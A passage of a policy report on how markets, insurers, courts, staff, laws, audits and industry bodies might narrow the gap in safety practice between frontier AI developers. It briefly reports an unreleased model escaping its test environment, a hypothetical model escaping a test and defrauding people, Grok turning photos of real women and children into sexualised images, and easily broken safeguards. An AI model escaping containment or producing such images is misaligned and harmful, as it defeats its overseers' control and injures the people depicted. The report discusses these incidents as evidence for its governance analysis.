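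Around the new year, users found that Grok would edit photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. On 6 January 2026, while the story was spreading, xAI announced it had raised $20 billion from investors, $5 billion more than its target. The following week the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said his department would put Grok on its networks.

xAI did change the practice that caused the outcry. X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers, and in mid-January it said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation. Governments therefore probably had more to do with the change than customers or investors did.

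There is little sign that the scandal improved xAI's safety practice more widely. xAI's index score nearly halved over the following months, and FAR.AI found the safeguards on a later model, Grok 4.5, easy to break.

xAI may have lost sales that outsiders can't see. Its founder, Elon Musk, is also the world's richest person, so the company can survive a loss of customers that would ruin a smaller rival. Its case shows that market discipline can fail to move a rich laggard with a powerful government customer. An ordinary start-up would probably find a similar scandal much harder to survive.

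Investors have also backed the developer with the best safety scores. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the largest such sale in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its reputation for care evidently did not deter buyers. But they may have bought the shares because the company was growing fast, and investors also financed xAI generously. If investors fund developers with both high and low safety scores, they put little pressure on developers to close the gap.

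### Insurers and courts

An insurer could act much like a regulator by inspecting each developer, charging careless ones more and refusing to cover the worst. Developers' insurance costs would then depend on how safe they are, with no need for a public score.

Many insurers have so far avoided the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, whose template policies many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for claims arising from any use of AI. An exclusion like this treats careful and careless developers alike and removes the insurer's reason to tell them apart, since it will not pay claims for either.

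Specialist insurers have begun to sell cover for AI risks. Armilla, a Canadian company, started selling cover in 2025 for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected, with insurers at Lloyd's of London carrying the risk. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance with audits against its own standard for AI agents. These arrangements are much closer to what a cap on the gap in safety practice requires, because someone measures the customer's practice and sets a price based on it. But both companies mainly serve businesses that use or sell AI tools, and their policies cover everyday failures, such as a chatbot giving customers wrong information.

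Insurance will probably never cover the largest risks in full. Saeri and colleagues counted losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, which is more than Anthropic raised in its record share sale. A developer that caused such a loss would go bankrupt before it had paid for all of it, so it has no financial reason to insure against the part it could not pay.

Lawsuits have nevertheless changed some practices. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had killed himself sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility but introduced parental controls the following month. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots with fictional personalities. The company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its bots in November 2025. US regulators opened an inquiry into both companies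 after the lawsuits but before these changes, so the lawsuits were not the only cause.

These cases had a known victim, a record of the conversations and a family willing to sue. A company that skips testing whether its model could help someone make biological weapons gives nobody grounds for a lawsuit unless an attack happens, and by then it may be impossible to show which model the attacker used.

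The size of a legal settlement is also a poor measure of how careful a developer is with dangerous capabilities. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over its use of pirated books. The misconduct was real, but the company has ranked first in every edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety index. Capping the gap in safety practice would require someone to compare all the developers, which courts don't do when they punish individual breaches.

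Amodei opposes any federal law that would weaken liability. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation, but does not think liability is enough by itself.

### Staff who leave or speak out

Employees know things that customers, investors and insurers don't, such as whether the company cut a test short. A developer that depends on a few hundred skilled researchers has to take their objections seriously.

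In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) describes how he and other departing leaders put the company on the defensive. Less than a year after these reassurances, OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safeguards in response to rivals. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that this came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

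Leike moved to Anthropic later that month. From Anthropic's point of view, the race to the top had worked as intended, because the company's reputation had attracted a leading safety researcher. But the move may have widened the gap between the two companies, because careful staff who leave a less careful developer for a more careful one take their influence and expertise with them. Such moves narrow the gap only if the company that lost the staff improves to stop others leaving.

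Staff objections had more effect when officials with legal power heard them. In April 2025 Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, whose signatories included former OpenAI employees, argued against a plan that would have ended the non-profit parent's control of OpenAI's business. The letter relied on OpenAI's founding documents, which commit the company to benefiting humanity rather than private owners. In May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. It made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and holding discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and could have taken the company to court.

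In its current policy, Anthropic gives employees a formal role by promising that staff can report breaches anonymously and that no contract will stop former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic shares its full risk reports internally, but in July 2026 it narrowed the guaranteed audience from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people, citing the sensitivity of some of the information and the company's growth. Other staff still receive a version with few redactions. The reason for the change is plausible, because information shared with thousands of people is hard to keep secret, but it leaves fewer people able to notice a problem.

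Staff pressure returned at OpenAI in September 2026. After the resignations and the former researchers' warnings, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that he was considering a voluntary pause with rival developers. The resignations came soon after the security failures and during the shortage of computing power, so it is hard to tell how much they influenced him.

### The Pentagon as a customer

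Governments could be the most powerful buyers. A defence ministry can demand information that no consumer would get and write the same safety conditions into every contract.

The US Defense Department used its power as a customer to press for fewer limits. Anthropic held one of the contracts worth up to $200 million that the department announced in July 2025. In February 2026 the department insisted on the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and lost business while OpenAI gained a contract. The department also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for companies under the influence of foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

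Anthropic gave up a different commitment in the same week. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that Amodei was due to meet defence officials just as the company removed its promise to pause. Anthropic kept its position on how the military could use its models but relaxed its position on how it would develop them. The two decisions may be unrelated, but they show that "safety" is too broad a word for what markets reward or punish.

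The day after the dispute came to a head, Anthropic's Claude app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Within days OpenAI amended its own agreement to explicitly limit domestic surveillance, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic. This is the clearest recent case of customers rewarding a developer for a restriction and a rival then moving towards it.

The case was also unusually easy for customers to judge, because the two companies had publicly taken different positions on a question anyone could understand, during a week of front-page news. Customers don't get such a clear public contrast when one developer tests a model for six weeks and another for two.

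The dispute also suggests that buyers cannot replace a regulator. A government department wants a capable product on its own terms, so if a developer's limits get in the way, it has a reason to prefer a rival with fewer limits. xAI's experience also suggests this, since the department bought Grok despite two scandals in six months.

### How a rival's carelessness becomes permission

A race to the top works only if careful developers maintain their standards while others catch up. Several have instead adopted competitor-contingent clauses, which make their own safety rules depend on what rivals do.

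In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself such an option. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company wrote that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions:

- OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements.
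- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective.

The public announcement is a real constraint, because it would bring criticism and let outsiders check the reasons. The condition on overall risk is much weaker than it sounds. If a careless rival had released a model that gives terrorists useful instructions for making a weapon, OpenAI could weaken the safeguards on a similar model and argue that the overall risk had hardly changed, since terrorists already had the rival's model. The condition becomes easier to meet as the rival does more harm.

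The last condition limits how far OpenAI could relax, but it ties that limit to the less safe developer when it should tie it to the safest. A cap of 3 points narrows the gap by making the invented laggard Cedar climb from 2 to 6 to stay within reach of Alder's 9. A clause like OpenAI's narrows it by letting Alder drop to anything above 2.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind and Meta included similar ideas in their frameworks of February 2025. Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta judged a model by whether it would uniquely enable a catastrophe. A model that only matched what a rival had already released would not do that, so a rival's careless release could move later models out of Meta's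 strictest category. Meta has since published a more detailed framework.

Anthropic, which had promised the most, also went furthest in rewriting its promises. In its first policy, the company said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

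The company removed this commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Some people had relied on the old promise. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, took the change as an admission that the company was no longer willing to make hard commitments, though he preferred that it drop the promise openly rather than break it quietly.

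Anthropic replaced the promise with three commitments that depend on its competitors. These are the terms in version 3.4, from July 2026:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor is close to one | It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
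| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay |

The table does not cover the situation a cap is meant for, in which several developers have highly capable models and one of them is careless. In that case neither of the first two commitments applies, and Anthropic has not promised to delay. One careless developer is enough to stop the second commitment from applying, however careful the others are.

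"Highly capable" is also a very high bar. It means a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or one that comes with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, probably because AI is doing the research. Only the third commitment applies to less capable models.

The second commitment is a relative standard. Much like a cap, it would keep Anthropic level with its careful rivals, but only once all its rivals are careful, when a cap is least needed. Anthropic would also judge whether the conditions are met, though it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

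Other parts of the policy make it harder for Anthropic to use its rivals as an excuse. If the company goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it has to explain in its public risk report how their models and safeguards compare with its own. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy must approve the report, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in the company, must also agree.

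### The companies' case for not stopping alone

Anthropic's defence is that a lone pause lets the least careful developers set the pace. A company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy, which could leave the world less safe than if it had continued. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a careful leader with a small lead likewise has to cut its precautions or lose to a more reckless rival.

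The argument requires that the careful company be meaningfully safer than whoever would replace it, that a pause be long enough for it to lose its position, and that its continued presence not push rivals to go faster. The first condition is plausible for Anthropic compared with xAI, given the evidence on both, but much less so for Anthropic compared with OpenAI. Every developer can also believe it is the responsible one, so the same argument can keep them all racing.

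Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Anthropic saw no need to pause at the time, according to Constantin. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It later said in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

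At the end of November, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next flagship model from that month until at least January. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company was using the time to, among other things, move well over 100 more people into security, alignment and monitoring work. The company had already fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was significant given the competition. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also put off the general release of new advanced models.

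Both companies therefore stopped some of their work without waiting for rivals to do the same. None of the three commitments required Anthropic's delay, but since April the company had stated explicitly that it remained free to pause for other reasons. The delays are evidence against the strong claim that a careful developer cannot stop unless its rivals do. The evidence is limited, because the delays were short, Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, and nobody has tried a year-long pause. The pauses also did not obviously narrow the gap in safety practice, since the two developers that slowed down had the best safety scores.

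A joint pause would remove the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone, but the companies have struggled to arrange one. Altman described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* stressed how hard it would be to get every leading developer to agree on any of them. Anthropic plans to finish its own rules for the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

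Both companies now say they need outside help. OpenAI complains of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Anthropic writes in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of a model that falls short.

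Better information could still backfire. If an inspector found that a laggard's safeguards were weak, OpenAI would have the confirmation its clause requires before it can relax its own safeguards. For inspection to raise standards, someone has to be able to make the laggard improve before its rivals use the finding to justify relaxing theirs.

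## What existing AI laws, audits and standards bodies can enforce

Customers, insurers and staff can put pressure on a careless developer, but a government can fine it or order its model off the market. Several governments now have laws for developers of the most capable models, and the companies have also set up voluntary schemes. To narrow the safety gap, a law or voluntary scheme has to cover the developers with the weakest safety practices, require more than they already do, check that they comply, and penalize violations heavily.

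| Regime | Whom it covers | What it requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Any developer offering such a model in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful models | Documentation for all models; testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports for the most powerful | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | The state attorney general |
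| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same companies | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report on new models and have a yearly outside audit | Independent auditors |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | Developers with revenue above $50 million; audits for the very largest | A framework, reports on new models and incidents, and licensed audits | The Commerce Department and licensed private verifiers |
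| White House accord (since September 2026) | The six companies that signed it | Internal controls, a team to test them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Each company's own auditor and board |

### Laws that hold companies to their own promises

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the company decides which capabilities count as dangerous and which safeguards they trigger.

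A law such as SB 53, which penalizes developers for breaking their own safety promises, gives a careful company a reason to promise less. If a developer promises safety practice worth 9 out of 10 and delivers 8, it breaks the law, while a far less careful developer that promises 2 and delivers 2 does not. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. There is no sign that the law caused this, but a company that breaks such a promise now risks a fine as well as embarrassment.

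Even this limited duty is hard to enforce when the promises are vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that also had a certain level of autonomy. California's attorney general does not appear to have announced any penalty. A framework as loose as xAI's would be even harder to enforce.

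SB 53 also requires covered companies to have a safety framework, bars them from making materially misleading statements about their risks, and protects employees who report dangers. These rules give outsiders more evidence for comparing developers, though nobody has to act on the comparison.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have set a minimum standard, although a vague one, that applied regardless of what the developer had promised. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended version follows California's approach instead.

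Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier AI developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, an account of this year's legislation by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition. An audit can establish whether a developer did what it said, but not necessarily whether its safety framework was any good.

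*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), distinguishes compliance assurance, which checks a company's conduct against its own framework, from adequacy assurance, which checks that framework against a public minimum. ARI's main criticism of the state laws is that they don't guarantee adequacy. It would eventually let accredited private verifiers check compliance, but would always leave adequacy to the government because it considers how much safety is enough a public policy question.

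### How far the EU's rules set a common standard

The EU goes further than the American states. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright, with some exemptions for open models. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, the developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply whatever the developer's own framework contains.

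The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can meet their obligations under the AI Act. It is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. When the Commission published the list of signatories in August 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. A company that hasn't signed is still bound by the act, but it has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

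Mistral is a signatory but has published no safety framework. Signatories with a systemic-risk model must write one and give it to the AI Office, but they don't have to publish all of it. Mistral could therefore have a framework that the Future of Life Institute cannot see, or it could have no model that triggers the duty. The AI Office is much better placed than the public to tell which.

Each signatory to the code sets its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, which the AI Office can then challenge, so the code still falls short of a fixed minimum standard. The code also expects signatories to keep up with the state of the art, but it sets no maximum gap in safety practice between them.

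The code also normally requires a signatory to bring in independent outside evaluators before it releases a systemic-risk model. The signatory can skip them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, meaning broadly that it is no more capable of the harm in question and has no new features that would raise the risk. The reference model must either have reached the market before the code was published in July 2025 or have been through the code's full risk assessment. The signatory must also know the reference model in detail, which will usually limit the choice to its own earlier models.

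This rule bases a requirement on models already on the market, whereas a cap would base it on the practice of the most careful developer. Older models had little assessment under the code, so they may be a weak reference. This probably does little harm, because a developer's new flagship model is usually more capable than its old ones and so would not qualify for the exemption. The exemption matters more for minor updates and for companies behind the frontier.

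Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission doesn't appear to have fined any model developer yet. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

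### Bills that would go further

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House in July 2026. The bill would add a check on whether a developer's framework is adequate. According to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, licensed private verifiers would assess whether a very large developer's framework is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk if the company follows it. This would make it harder for Cedar to comply by promising little.

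The bill applies this test only to the largest companies. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the revenue threshold is $50 million for coverage and $5 billion for very large developers. A company like Mistral would have to publish a framework, but a verifier probably wouldn't have to judge it. This limit makes some sense because audits are expensive and the largest companies usually have the most dangerous models. But the two thresholds could leave a less careful company with lighter duties than a more careful one.

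*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, says the July version would also have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model in an emergency, even one used only inside the company. That version would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier developers. The bill was still before a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. In November Trahan released a revised version with what Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, call a federal floor on AI legislation. They put the odds of Congress acting within months at well above zero but thought the states were more promising.

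California may move first. Hashim and colleagues report that a study commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended placing independent monitors inside the labs and giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns and to "cap" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Such a cap would limit how fast capabilities advance rather than the gap in safety practice between developers. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature on the recommendations from January.

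The Australian government announced on 10 November that it plans to require every frontier AI company operating in the country to maintain security controls, accept independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, with a new regulator to enforce the rules. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there is no draft law yet, and that the government hasn't specified the penalties or which models would be covered.

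ARI's blueprint comes closest to capping the gap. The regulator would set minimum standards for every covered framework and revise them in regular cycles, based on what the best developers have shown to be feasible. The required margin of safety could never fall below the previous cycle's level. If the floor were 4 and Alder showed that practice at level 9 was feasible, the regulator could raise the floor to 6 in the next cycle. The floor would stay at 6 even if Alder later relaxed its own practice.

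This would avoid levelling down. The regulator would still have to judge how far to raise the standard each time, so Cedar could remain well behind Alder for years. A leader might also push for expensive requirements that suit it better than its rivals. ARI tries to limit this by giving the regulator the final decision and drawing on government and independent research as well as companies' evidence.

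### What a breach costs

A fine deters a company only if it is large compared with what the company gains by breaking the rule. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The July FRONTIER Act would set the maximum at $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Breaching an emergency order under the Act could cost up to $10 million and lead to criminal charges, according to PolicyRisk.

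By this report's own arithmetic, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue equals about 11 days of revenue (0.03 × 365) for any company large enough to face the percentage. A company earning $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day.

| Maximum penalty | Amount for a company earning $40 billion a year | Time the company needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | 11 days |
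| California, per violation | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 39 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $10 million | 2 hours 11 minutes |

If skipping some tests let this company release a model 30 days early, and the model added 10 percent to its revenue during those days, the company would gain about $330 million. A single $1 million fine would equal 0.3 percent of that gain. The EU's maximum fine would be more than three times the gain, so a chance of paying it above about 27 percent would deter a company that cared only about revenue. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the chance of paying it also depends on whether anyone discovers the skipped tests.

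These figures overstate the gain, because revenue isn't profit. They may also understate the US penalties, since a court could count one careless release as many violations. A $1 million daily penalty for a whole year would total $365 million, or 0.9 percent of the company's revenue. Even so, the state penalties alone are too small to change a large developer's decisions, so they have to work through publicity or the threat of further legal action.

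A percentage fine also helps limit the gap because it penalizes a $400 million company and a $40 billion company in proportion to their size. The EU's €15 million alternative makes the maximum proportionally heavier for companies with turnover below €500 million, which could include some laggards. None of these maximums depends on how far behind a developer is, but regulators may consider the gravity of a breach when they set the actual fine. In the Gujarat audit trial, the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, were the ones that improved.

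### How the US government stopped one model

Keeping a model off the market costs a developer much more than most fines. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable the model. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

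A government that wants to stop a powerful American company from releasing a model can do so within days, without a new AI law. If a careless release brought the same response, a developer would have far more to lose than the $1 million California can fine it.

But the government did not publish a standard that Fable 5 had failed, so other developers could not tell how to avoid a similar suspension. ARI complains that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The suspension also fell on the developer with the best score in the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, and FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

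A powerful model may need to be stopped even if its developer is careful, because the risk also depends on what the model can do. Stopping it is a reasonable use of emergency powers, but it doesn't address the gap in safety practice between developers. Without public criteria, outsiders also can't rule out other motives. The government had been in open conflict with Anthropic since February over the military's use of Anthropic's models.

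ARI proposes more limits on such a power. A named senior official could halt development or release at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These conditions would make arbitrary orders harder to issue, but they would also make the power unsuitable for dealing with a merely careless developer, whose poor practices may not pose an imminent threat.

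### Private verifiers and who pays them

Governments have few staff who can test a frontier model, which is the main argument for licensing private companies to do it. In outline, the government would set the outcomes it wants, such as an acceptably low risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. It would then license several independent verification organisations (IVOs), each of which would develop its own tests for those outcomes. A developer would hire one IVO and receive a certificate if it passed. The government could revoke the licence of an IVO whose work proved unreliable.

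In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a law professor now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an early version called "regulatory markets", in which developers would have to buy oversight from a private regulator that could penalise them. The policy analyst Dean Ball proposes a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers that join would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Fathom, a non-profit, has turned a similar design into model legislation.

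Ball offers the protection because he thinks lawsuits are a poor way to govern AI development. He argues that general-purpose AI is like electricity, and nobody sues the electricity company when a customer uses power to commit a crime. Lawsuits also let judges and juries who lack technical knowledge set the first safety standards, based on whichever cases reach court. He worries that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months while they compete with China. Ball would still hold companies liable for their own accidents, such as a model escaping from a test and defrauding people.

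A voluntary scheme cannot limit the safety gap by itself, because developers with weak safety practices can stay out. They would lose the scheme's protection from lawsuits, but lawsuits are already a weak threat for harms that are hard to trace to one model. The protection might still attract some of these developers that a quality mark alone would not, because it is most valuable to those whose models are easiest to misuse. Its appeal depends on courts being likely to hold unprotected developers liable, which is uncertain.

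LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a Connecticut pilot that lets the state approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it. Virginia is studying how to license verifiers. California's SB 813 began as a proposed liability shield, which LawAI says failed, but the Transparency Coalition lists SB 813 among the laws enacted in 2026, in a form that asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for verifiers. The coalition also lists AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from selling AI audits.

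The main objection, raised by LawAI, is that certifiers have a financial reason to be lenient if developers select and pay them. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares them with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to another agency if one refused to give the top rating. Governments had certified the agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten the agencies' survival.

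The same process would hide a safety gap. Cedar would go to the most lenient verifier, Alder might choose a stricter one for its reputation, and both would get a certificate. Competing verifiers may also measure different things, which makes it hard to tell how far apart two developers are. Capping the gap would require verifiers to share at least some tests, which would remove part of the variety that Ball and Fathom want.

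Fathom replies that the FRONTIER Act would hold all verifiers to one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and that they would lose their licence if their work did not hold up in practice. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the bill also includes conflict-of-interest rules. Losing a licence would end a verifier's business, a much heavier penalty than the rating agencies faced. But the threat only works if poor work is discovered in time. Everyday chatbot faults show up within weeks, whereas a verifier's approval of weak safeguards against biological weapons could go undetected until someone uses the model to make such a weapon.

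Another reply is that financial markets already rely on auditors paid by the companies they audit. The Transparency Coalition makes this argument and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the fraudulent accounts of the energy company Enron. Scholl accepts that Andersen's customers left, but says governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. AI would probably have even fewer qualified verifiers, so a government might hesitate to revoke one's licence for the same reason.

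The critics' proposals differ. If the government assigned verifiers, developers could not shop around for one, and in the Gujarat trial random assignment was part of a package that made auditors much more honest. Scholl points out that government assignment would also remove the competition for clients that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. Losing that competition matters only if developers would otherwise choose the verifier with the best methods, but his own account of their incentives suggests they would choose the cheapest and fastest.

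ARI combines the two systems. The government would do all the checking at first, because no healthy market of verifiers exists. Later, the developer would be examined for each type of risk by the government and by a verifier it chose. If enough verifiers became available, the developer would choose one and the government would assign another. Comparing the two sets of findings would make a lenient verifier easier to spot. The government would always do some examinations itself.

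LawAI prefers requiring developers to buy liability insurance. A developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but the insurer would lose its own money if it underestimated the risk, whereas a verifier risks only its licence and reputation. The argument is good where an insurer can afford the losses, but no insurer could pay for the largest disasters. The government would probably have to cover losses above some limit, which would leave the insurer little reason to care about the worst outcomes.

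### An industry body that polices its members

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) would both set the rules and check compliance. Most proposals cite as the model FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an equivalent for AI on 14 July 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of deployment in the United States.

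Thomas describes how such a body could enforce its rules. Membership would be compulsory for developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. Staff would examine a company's practices throughout each model's life, even if the company uses the model only internally. The body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing or stricter monitoring, and its government supervisor could suspend a model or impose a large fine. A developer could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervisor, and finally to a federal court.

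Industry bodies have an obvious reason to write weak rules. Thomas would give independent members a small majority on the board and let the supervisor demand a rule by a deadline, then write its own if the response was inadequate. He also expects rivals to help, because each rule costs some companies more than others, so at least one developer will usually gain from strict enforcement against the rest. For example, a careful developer would want the body to enforce rules it already follows. But if every leading company finds the same rule expensive, none of them gains from enforcing it, and the supervisor is the only protection against weak rules.

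Thomas would fund the body through a charge on providers of computing power, which would pass it on to everyone who uses AI. This would weaken the influence of any single developer. The Council on Foreign Relations would go further and bar AI companies from funding the work of defining what "safe" means, but let them pay for shared testing equipment. Its experts also warn that outsiders currently see a model only when its developer agrees, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. An SRO without guaranteed access could examine only what its members chose to show it.

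No AI standards body has legal powers. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. There is no clear confirmation that it has opened.

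*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The new body would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, says that the body would turn the companies' existing promises into specific, testable standards, and that the companies had not decided whether it would test models itself.

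Testable standards would improve on the present frameworks because outsiders could compare companies on the same measure. But nobody has explained what the standards body could do to a member that fails a test. Without a supervisor, the members would also have to agree to enforce the rules against themselves.

### The White House accord

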